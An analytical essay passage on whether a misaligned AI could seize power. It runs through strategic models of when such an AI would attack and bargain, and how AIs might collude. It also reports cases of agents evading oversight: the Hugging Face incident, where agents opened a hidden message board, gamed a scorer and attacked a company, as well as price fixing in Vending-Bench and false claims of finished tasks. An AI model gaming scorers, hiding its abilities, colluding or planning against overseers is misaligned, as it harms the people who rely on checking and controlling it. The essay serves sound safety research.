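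Some people have done more for an AI without being asked. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, and brought it back for paying customers after many of them protested. OpenAI (2026) says some customers had asked for more time to move their work to other models. Others had become attached to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, the #keep4o movement accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) that some users were trying to make replacements.

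Yudkowsky and Soares stress that GPT-4o wasn't trying to win supporters, and suggest that a clever AI that did try could win far more. The protests are good evidence that people can become loyal to something that only sends them text. They delayed the model's retirement by about six months, but OpenAI did retire it, and The Decoder reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That would be 100,000 people for every hundred million users, which is plenty for a protest but very few for running a country. The campaigners also acted openly and mostly wanted to keep a product they liked, and many might have refused to break the law for it.

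### Directing unskilled hands

A willing helper may lack the skill to do the job. An AI could hire a trained person, who costs more and may recognise a suspicious request, or guide an untrained one through each step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI guidance helps beginners. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without help from staff. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet.

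Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made things worse. So few people finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the benefit.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance, and its members tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much bigger difference. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the main sequence.

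Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not have known enough to spot the AI's mistakes or ask the right questions. The models gave clear instructions for routine procedures but made mistakes on a task that depended on exact details. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. About 40% of the people with AI never sent it a picture, so its only information about their work was what they told it.

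People in the trial decided what to do and could ask an AI for advice. The trial didn't test an AI directing a worker, which Lee's imagined society of people with cameras and earpieces would depend on. Such an AI could demand a photograph after every step or watch through a camera, and might notice mistakes that the worker didn't know enough to ask about. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so better models with a constant view of the work could help beginners much more. They would need to recognise objects more reliably than the agents that couldn't identify a coat hanger.

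### Checking the work

Workers know more about their own effort than their employer does, which makes it hard for the employer to get a job done properly. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Every employer has it, but it may be worse for an AI that can't visit the workplace. Suppose an AI pays someone to replace a seal in a pump. A photograph can show that the new seal is in place, but not that the worker tightened the bolts correctly, so the AI may learn about a loose bolt only when the pump leaks.

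Small failure rates compound over a long project. If a project has 20 steps and workers do each one properly 95% of the time, all 20 go right only about 36% of the time. Inspectors who found and fixed four out of five mistakes would raise the success rate to 99% for each step and about 82% for the whole project. So an AI could manage a fairly unreliable workforce, provided it could afford inspectors and trust them to be honest.

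Companies routinely use contracts, inspections and insurance to get reliable work from the people they hire, and an AI with an ordinary-looking business could do the same. It would have more trouble with secret work, because it couldn't take a dishonest contractor to court or hire a well-known inspection firm to examine something illegal. A worker who realised this could demand more money, or keep the payment and do nothing.

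Keeping workers ignorant of the AI's plan protects its secrecy but makes their work worse. A worker who doesn't know what a machine is for is less likely to notice that a part is wrong and suggest another. If the AI wants workers to show initiative and good judgement, it has to explain more, which gives them more to reveal. This is a bigger problem for building something new than for routine jobs, because things often go wrong in ways the AI could not have planned for.

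### How many people can keep a secret

The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know about a plan. If each of n people independently has a chance q of revealing it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

(1 − q)^(nt)

Suppose q is 0.5%, so that a person would keep the secret for 200 years on average if they lived that long. A plan known to 10 people then has about an 86% chance of staying secret for three years. The chance falls to about 22% with 100 people, and to less than one in three million with 1,000. If q were ten times smaller, a plan known to 1,000 people would have a 22% chance.

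Nobody knows the right value of q. Researchers can estimate it from real conspiracies, but they can study only the ones that came to light, which makes people look more talkative than they are. Counting the people who knew is also hard. A government programme may employ thousands of people of whom only a few dozen understand its purpose, and counting all of them as conspirators makes people look better at keeping secrets than they are.

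People who share a secret also influence whether the others keep it. If one conspirator confesses, investigators can question the rest, and if one disappears after threatening to talk, the others may stay quiet. A leak doesn't always end a plan, because the police may ignore a caller who says that their employer, whom they have never met, seems to be a machine.

An AI's risk of being exposed probably depends most on how many people know its aim, which could be far fewer than the number who help. A thousand contractors who each believe they are doing an ordinary job have no secret to reveal. But they leave invoices, messages and deliveries that someone could later piece together, and a larger project leaves more of this evidence. An AI that told nobody its aim would still run that risk, and it would have no front man to speak for it and no ally who could correct its mistakes.

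## Opponents and partners of similar ability

The people piecing that evidence together could use AI too. A model that reads a million invoices overnight might find a pattern in the deliveries that human investigators wouldn't have had time to look for. Grace argued more generally in her critique for AI Impacts that a misaligned AI would be competing with humans who have the best AI tools of the day. An agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. Even if tools only narrow the gap, the AI gains power more slowly and people have longer to stop it.

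### Humans with AI tools

Grace thinks an agent might still have some advantages over a person with a tool. It may be impossible to train a tool with the same abilities without producing an agent. An agent also knows the final goal at every step, while a tool is given only part of the task. And an agent's abilities are quicker to use, which matters because people who can multiply in their heads do it more often than people who have to find a calculator. Grace expects speed to matter mainly for small, hurried tasks, since anyone making a large financial decision will find the calculator. So agents should do best in situations that change quickly, and humans with tools should remain competitive in big projects such as scientific research.

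A takeover attempt would probably include both fast attacks and slow preparation. A cyberattack can be over before a person has read the first warning, so defenders would have to let their own AI respond without asking them. During years of quiet preparation, defenders would have time to consult as many tools as they liked, provided they knew that something was wrong.

Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because humans could no longer improve the program's play. But a weak player who copies a strong program's moves still plays as well as the program does. To match an opponent who has a program, the player needs one that is as good and can be trusted.

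### Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis

Barak and Edelman expect humans to have such programs in other fields. Applied to AI systems, their distinction between short-term and long-term goals gives roughly this argument:

1. To take over, a misaligned AI must be more powerful than the humans of its own time, who will have short-term AI systems to help them.
2. It will be that much more powerful only if, in several key areas, AI systems with long-term goals are the only powerful ones.
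3. Short-term systems will probably be powerful too.
4. So a misaligned AI with long-term goals will probably not overpower humanity.

They call the condition in the second step Hypothesis 2. Hypothesis 1, which they accept for the sake of argument, is only that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. If Hypothesis 2 were true, a country that used only short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage, so most countries would probably come to rely on systems that might have plans of their own.

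They doubt it mainly because they think superior intelligence helps little with long-range plans. They add that engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system. For example, ideas from AlphaZero helped improve Stockfish, a chess program that did not use reinforcement learning, and by 2022 Stockfish could beat programs that did. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. A person with a modest tool might therefore be able to check a plan that only a brilliant AI could devise.

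That helps people who are deciding whether to follow an AI's advice. A hostile AI wouldn't show them its plan, so they would also need ways to block plans they hadn't seen. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write software with a mathematical proof of its security. This is a short-term task because a computer can check the proof, and the software would also protect against human criminals.

But the hostile AI may be newer than the defenders' tools. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario set mainly in 2027, the leading AI company has two strong competitors only a month behind. If AI ability doubled every four months, a month's lead would make the newest system about 19% more capable than its competitors, and a year's lead would make it eight times as capable. Defenders might cope with tools that were a month old, but probably not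 with tools that were a year old.

Organisations may also be slow to use the tools they have. Finding a weakness in a hospital's computers doesn't help until somebody installs the repair, which the hospital may put off for months because it can't switch off its equipment. An attacker can look for the hospital that is slowest to install repairs. Grace points out that people have good reason to avoid AI systems whose values they can't check. This caution would keep some misaligned systems out of important jobs, but it would also delay the use of reliable ones for defence.

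A more serious worry is that the tools may be misaligned too. Barak and Edelman think training on short tasks is unlikely to produce a system with long-term plans. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded whenever its code passes tests, and that later also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score on the current task to get high scores on later ones. They consider this fear unfounded, because the training rewarded each task separately and gave the system no reason to sacrifice one task for another. Similarly, GPT-3 learned to predict the next word, but it doesn't repeat a single word forever to make its own text easy to predict.

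This is a good argument about systems that train only on short, separate tasks. But leading models now work for hours at a time, and their developers have strong commercial reasons to train them on longer jobs. A system that never thinks beyond its current task is also an odd choice for protecting people from a plan lasting years. Defenders could ask it narrow questions, such as how someone might gain control of a power grid by 2030, but they would have to think of the right ones.

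### Ability against numbers

Defenders with weaker tools might still win because there are more of them. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far greater numbers can make up for lower individual ability in battle. Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one fighter from each side puts enemies out of action.

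If the fighting consists of duels, each side's strength is its numbers multiplied by its individual effectiveness, and the sides are evenly matched when aA = bB. This is Lanchester's linear law. If everyone can fire at any enemy, losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB², which is the square law. The number of fighters is squared because a larger side does more damage and also has more fighters to absorb the damage it takes.

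| Outnumbered by | Effectiveness needed, linear law | Effectiveness needed, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100 to 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

An AI outnumbered 100 to 1 would therefore need to be 10,000 times as effective as each opponent if they all fought it together. If it could fight them one after another, it would need to be only 100 times as effective, even under the square law, because each fight would use up a hundredth of its strength. So it matters a great deal whether an AI's opponents share what they know. The AI has a much easier task if a bank, a police force and a data centre each deal with an odd incident separately than if they work together.

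The laws are a poor guide in other ways. They treat the numbers on each side as fixed, but people can change sides, as the Tlaxcaltecs did when they joined Cortés, and an AI can copy itself. Karnofsky estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of copies. The laws also assume that everyone is fighting, whereas most of the AI's opponents might not know there was a conflict. If many computers run the same software, one weakness may let an attacker into all of them, so having more computers would not give the defenders extra protection. The laws also treat effectiveness as a single number, but it depends on the task. An AI that outthinks everyone but has no means of acting physically can't carry sandbags, however many copies of it there are.

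### Rivals that force an early attack

A misaligned AI might also have to compete with other misaligned AIs. The physicist titotal thinks this would spoil most plans to build up power quietly for years. If one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with pencils, each is a mortal threat to the other. An AI's next version is also a rival if developers have changed its goals, and a test version can expect its developers to replace it soon.

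An AI that waits to attack grows stronger but also faces more rivals. titotal models the choice of when to attack using P, the chance that the AI would defeat humanity if it attacked now, and N, the number of competing AIs, adjusted for their strength. If all the AIs are equally likely to win the struggle that follows, the AI's overall chance of winning is P/N.

Suppose P starts at 1% and N at 1. If P doubles every year and N grows by half, the AI's overall chance rises to about 6% in year seven, when P reaches its maximum of 100%, and then falls, so the AI should wait until year seven. If instead P grows by half every year and N doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so it should attack at once, despite a 99% chance of failure. It should still attack at once if P starts at one in a million.

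titotal therefore expects slowly improving AIs to make a stream of doomed attempts, which would warn everybody else. Other AIs might sabotage AI research or stage a disaster to frighten people out of building rivals, and some might inform on one another to win human trust. titotal believes that taking over the world is so hard that rivals will multiply faster than any AI's chance of success, but accepts that this is probably a minority view among people who work on AI safety. If an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within months, few rivals would appear in time to matter.

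In the model, an AI can choose only when to attack, but an AI with a 1% chance of winning might prefer to work for humans in return for a small but reliable share of what it wants. The argument also depends on AIs wanting to control everything, since an AI that only wants to finish this week's task has little to fear from a rival next year. Rivals can also compromise. An AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue ones could agree to make 70% red and 30% blue, which both might prefer to a war.

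### Why enemies can usually find a deal

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why some compromise like this usually exists. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1. The first side would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the sides c₁ and c₂. The first side can expect p − c₁ from fighting and the second can expect 1 − p − c₂, so both prefer peace if the first side's share, x, satisfies

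p − c₁ ≤ x ≤ p + c₂

If an AI had a 30% chance of beating humanity and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 20% and 40% of the prize. Since war always involves some losses, there is always a range of deals both sides would accept, at least if they can divide the prize and neither enjoys gambling.

Fearon thought the main reasons for war were private information and the difficulty of making binding promises. Each side knows its own strength better than the other's and has a reason to exaggerate it to get a better deal. An AI might instead hide its abilities during tests, because revealing them would invite stricter controls. Humans could then offer it much less than it would accept, without realising it was strong enough to fight.

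Binding promises are hard to make when power is shifting. Suppose the prize is an income of 1 a year for ten years, and war costs each side a tenth of whatever remains. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90% chance from next year onwards. If humans fight now, they can expect 70% of 10, minus the cost of 1, which is 6. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 80% of the remaining nine years' income, leaving them at most 1.8. Even if they keep all of this year's income, their total is at most 2.8, so they do better by fighting now. The AI would probably lose that war, so it would willingly promise to demand less later, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger.

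A quickly improving AI would be about the worst possible partner for such a deal, whether the other side is human or another AI. A slowly improving AI has a reason to attack a faster one before the gap grows, even if the faster one sincerely offers to share. Human enemies also limit their wars by agreeing to spare cities and civilians, but an AI may have nothing similar for humans to spare in return.

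### Trade between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look for a way to prevent conflict between humans and misaligned AIs. They argue that the two sides would start in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans can shut an AI down or change its goals, so the AI has a reason to disempower them first. That gives humans a reason to act before the AI does.

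Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. With economic rights, AIs and humans could make many small exchanges. Either side could stop trading if the other cheated, and both would lose the benefits of future trade if they went to war.

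Whether trade keeps an AI from attacking depends on how much the trade is worth compared with an attack. Suppose an AI gains 5 units a year from trading with humans, while an attack has a 50% chance of gaining 60 units and a 50% chance of gaining nothing. The attack is worth 30 units on average, so the AI should keep trading if it expects more than six years of trade. Later, the AI may have a 95% chance of winning and need humans so little that trade is worth only 1 unit a year. The attack is then worth 57 units on average, so the AI should keep trading only if it expects more than 57 years of trade.

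Trade therefore looks like a better safeguard while AIs still need people to repair their power lines than after robots can do it. The economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give AIs less reason to attack, but would also make it easier for them to accumulate money and property they could use in an attack. Grace thinks AIs may otherwise lack these resources. The proposal may still be worthwhile if AIs would get the money anyway through human front men, because an AI that owns property openly is easier to watch. If refusing AIs these rights would keep them poor, the proposal looks much riskier.

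### Whether AIs would combine against humans

AIs could also make their deals with one another and leave humans out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AIs to coordinate even if their goals differ. Yudkowsky's argument is roughly this:

1. Several superintelligent AIs could each get more of what they want by working together and dividing the gains than by letting humans play them off against one another.
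2. They could make the deal reliable by inspecting one another's code, predicting one another's decisions, or jointly building a system that all of them trust.
3. Humans could do none of this, so they couldn't be part of the deal.
4. The AIs would therefore keep a balance of power among themselves, and it would not protect humans.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the hope that humans could turn misaligned AIs against one another. That hope relies on AIs with different goals having no loyalty to one another, and on humans acting first, which lets them choose the conditions in which the AIs meet and make betrayal advantageous. The essay presents the usual arguments for cooperation, based on inspecting code and predicting decisions, as plausible, and, as the title suggests, it also tries to make the case on more ordinary grounds.

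European powers were bitter rivals in the nineteenth century but still divided most of Africa among themselves. Their rivalry usually did not protect local rulers, though it sometimes helped. Siam, for example, stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a border with the other.

The second premise seems the weakest for AIs like today's. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read its goals from them reliably. An AI that received a copy of a rival's network might learn little about whether the rival would keep its word, and it couldn't be sure that the copy was genuine. Much more capable AIs might solve this problem, but humans might then be able to use the same methods to find out which AIs to trust.

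It is also unclear why the AIs would have to side with one another. Two AIs would surely rather toss a coin for control of the world than both be shut down, but one might do better still by warning humans about the other, if humans could make it a worthwhile offer that it believed. Yudkowsky would reply that humans can't model a superintelligence well enough to be good partners. That reply is strong when humans are far behind, but weaker when they have tools nearly as capable as the AIs.

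### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that designers can prevent collusion by choosing how AI systems work together. He updated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which describes an arrangement much like a large organisation. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, and humans choose which plan to use. Specialised systems then carry it out in stages while different ones check the budget and the results.

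According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely, watch one another's choices over many rounds, and all know that they are in this position. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, especially if a single informer can ruin the scheme. Designers would often want such variety for other reasons. A company hires auditors who had no part in preparing the accounts, and it can choose AI systems for auditing in the same way. A system that remembers nothing of earlier questions also has no way to return a favour.

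A plot is more likely to be reported if the AIs checking one another differ in how they reason. Suppose there are 20 AIs, and each has a 5% chance of reporting a plot. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 independent AIs, that chance falls to 0.6%. But if all 20 are copies that reason identically, they make the same decision, so the chance that nobody reports it is 95%.

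Yudkowsky objects that superintelligent AIs would not decide independently. Each would see that they all do better by staying silent, and designers who think they have made betrayal attractive may have overlooked a strategy that the AIs can find. Drexler replied in an online discussion that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not just general remarks about smart entities. That is a fair demand, but people who intend to rely on the approach also need strong evidence. Drexler's case is most convincing for many specialised systems that answer limited questions, and much less convincing for two powerful agents left to argue with each other for months.

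King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes work claiming that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and that diverse AI systems could balance and correct one another instead. The researchers report that agents can influence one another without central control. This could help if careful agents influence careless ones, but bad habits could spread in the same way.

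### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the test included programs that nobody could break into in the required way. These agents aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found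 no plan to take over anything.

The agents organised quickly. They had a universal way to cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), although they believed the scorer would detect it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the board handed its work to a successor with more computing power when its own budget was running out. The successor became the main coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents passed work to others and developed rules for managing shared equipment, though these rules sometimes failed and conflict followed.

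Some agents even risked failing their own task to run experiments that might help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. This behaviour is a problem for Barak and Edelman, whose imaginary AI programmer would never sacrifice one task for another. The cases differ, though, because the agents gave up their own success to help other agents, not to gain future rewards for themselves. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which might explain the behaviour. Still, the experiments show that an agent with a short task can end up serving a larger project that its developer never intended.

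Drexler's conditions fit the incident well.

| Collusion is easier when | What happened in the incident |
|---|---|
| It needs few participants | About 1,200 agents took part |
| It survives if some refuse | Most agents never joined, and the work continued |
| The participants are similar | About 95% of those in the attack ran on one unreleased model |
| They can communicate freely | OpenAI tried to isolate them, but they found a channel |
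| They can watch one another over many rounds | Messages stayed on the board for days |
| They know they share a situation | Many compared notes about the same test |

The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because only the number of participants should have made collusion harder. He regards limits on communication as a practical part of good design, and OpenAI had intended to have them. The main lesson for his proposal is that if safety depends on keeping rival AIs apart, the barriers between them have to hold.

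The incident provides little evidence on whether rival AIs would cooperate, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, with the same training and similar aims. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up about 5% of the agents and came from the same developer. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. They recognised that it was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. An AI from another company, with different training and a conflicting goal, might not have been inclined to help them.

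### Competing models

In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, several models run machines at the same location, compete for the same customers and can write to one another. Andon Labs reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its competitors, who agreed and raised theirs. The model also kept its best suppliers secret and sent competitors to expensive ones.

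The models colluded against their customers while one of them also cheated its partners. This resembles the collusion against humans that Yudkowsky fears, but price fixing requires hardly any loyalty or trust, because anyone can see a price cut and respond the next day. A secret plan against humans would need far more trust, since a partner could end it at once by reporting it. The test was a simulation in which success meant making money, so it is better evidence that models can find such deals than that they would take serious risks to keep them.

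Agents can also make one another less safe without agreeing on anything. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could use tools and talk to several people, and some of the researchers tried to make them misbehave. The agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it hadn't. Agents like these would be dangerous in large groups but bad at conspiring, since they might obey an investigator or wrongly tell their partners that a job was done.

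### Using AI to investigate AI

The Hugging Face investigation was also a small trial of humans with AI tools. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack, so the defenders were slow. Wijk and colleagues then had six days on site to examine about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long for a person to read. They spent roughly $400,000 of computing credits on AI agents that searched and summarised the records, and say the job would have been completely infeasible in that time without this help.

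Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, mostly as small and obvious tests. Checking by hand caught some of the errors. A model from a different developer, working separately on the same records, might have caught more because it would have had less in common with the agents it was investigating.

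## How many people an AI population needs to keep running

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the agents that helped investigate them, ran in data centres that people keep powered, cooled and repaired. An AI that beat every opponent would still need somebody or something to do this work. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would do all of it without people. In January 2026, she described what that would take in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

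### What self-sufficiency requires

To avoid shutting down, the AIs would need robots that could repair and eventually replace their power stations, power lines and data centres. Making more copies might be easy at first, because the AIs could shrink their models and fit more of them on the same hardware. Once those efficiency gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. To keep growing after that, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's AIs clearly can't do all this.

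An AI might know how to run a power station while people still ran all of them. If those people died, it would have to build and install robots before the power failed. Cotra expects the gap between AIs being able to do such work and actually doing it to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself. That seems plausible for AI companies and chip designers, but less so for electricity companies, which keep their equipment for decades.

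*Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a later post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, divides the path to full automation into stages. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least some output without people. Farming hasn't reached it, because if every farm worker stopped work today, the tractors would stand still and output would fall to zero. An industry reaches parity when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. A barely self-sufficient AI population would have reached adequacy in everything that goes into producing and running AI. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Cotra's median date for parity in AI production is mid-2032. The Redwood author's median is late 2034 for a broader milestone that includes winning wars.

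### Why an AI might keep people alive

A writer for AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would be committing suicide. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them.
2. It can't survive without electricity and replacement chips, which people currently supply.
3. It can't be confident of doing this work itself until it has tried.
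4. So killing everyone before then would put its own goals at serious risk.

The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and engineers have not written down much of the knowledge needed to replace them. An AI could practise the necessary work in advance, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory or a power grid much more easily than they would notice that it had hostile goals.

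Some online commentators reply that the AI wouldn't need a chip industry right away. They imagine everyone dies and leaves behind one very capable AI, a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots collect more panels and chips from empty buildings, build more robots from scavenged parts, and take as long as they like to work out how to make new chips. If the AI had 10 million chips that each lasted six years in use, and ran only 100,000 at a time, its stock would last 600 years, assuming unused chips don't decay.

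This reply weakens the requirement. The AI would only have to become self-sufficient before its spares ran out, and it might need far simpler factories than a human economy does, because it could accept slow production. But it would already need robots good enough to do the scavenging and its own power supply, because the grid could fail within days or weeks of losing its operators. Its survival would also depend on skills it had never tested. A patient AI would probably prefer to wait while companies automated their own mines, factories and power stations, since nobody would find that suspicious.

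The argument also applies to fewer people than it seems to. An AI that needed 50 million workers would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the people who fed and cared for them, but not necessarily the rest of the world's population. An AI also wouldn't necessarily kill everyone once it could. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would kill a large share of humanity but probably not cause extinction.

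### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine *Asterisk* when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will happen within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects repair and staff costs and thin profits more than any missing invention. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype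 with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

He particularly emphasizes durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If other robots can repair it with 10 hours of work, repairs take up a tenth of the fleet's time. If a repair takes 100 hours, including making new parts, the fleet has no time for anything else. Durability therefore affects both what robots cost and whether they could sustain themselves at all.

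Cotra thinks poor control software limits humanoid robots more than poor hardware does. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful, and the date would depend on how quickly factories could make more. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, though from a tiny base.

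They also asked what would happen if humanoids became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create huge demand. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Current production of reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for force, would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They concluded that 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At a constant 10 million a year, making Lee's 100 million robots would take ten years. If output started at 10 million and doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourth year.

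Kokotajlo expects much faster growth. As Luisa Rodriguez describes his view, superintelligent AI would convert the world's car factories to robot production and create a robot economy within months. Denain and Rivière find that converting a car factory in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, so "months" looks optimistic for a whole economy. They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and a superintelligence might do it faster. But the superintelligence would need people at first, since factories making 10 million humanoid robots a year would employ roughly 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

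### Self-replicating machinery

Cotra thinks an AI might not have to copy today's industry. A superintelligence could direct people and robots in biological laboratories and develop tiny machines that reproduce themselves from common materials, as bacteria do within hours. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough smart AIs would probably find something eventually, but thinks it might take decades. He says that aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

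Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this idea. They say that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of some complex systems, yet they expect a superintelligence to design new life forms rapidly. The tension is real but doesn't rule the idea out, because an AI could test many designs without predicting which would work. Testing would take time and a laboratory, so sudden success is less likely. Bacteria prove that self-replicating machinery is possible, but they don't mine quartz or run language models, so the AI would have to invent much more than a new microbe. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that defenders could also interfere, for example by shutting down laboratories that make DNA to order.

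### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

According to the OECD, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, only about 37% would survive, and if each ruined one in 10,000, about 90% would. Tiny adjustments to the process can therefore decide whether a factory is worth running. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says that getting enough working chips depends on expertise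 that is hard to replicate, even for a company that can spend tens of billions of dollars on a plant.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI on these jobs before anybody disappeared, because automating them would be profitable. She adds that more general AIs could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits would be that large, since he assumes that factories have already automated most routine jobs and keep people mainly for when a machine needs fixing. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make, so anything that helped it run more factories would be profitable.

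The limited evidence on chip factories suggests that the knowledge needed to run them is moving into software faster than the physical work is moving to robots. Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports a TSMC executive's statement that AI had reduced the need for engineers at its plants. If an engineer in Taiwan can adjust a machine in America, the job is done over a network connection, and an AI could learn it from the same data. In DIGITIMES's *The 'Lights-Out' Factory*, speakers from the suppliers Microsoft, Advantech and Nvidia go further and describe a rapid shift to chip factories that run without people. These companies sell the technology, so they may be exaggerating.

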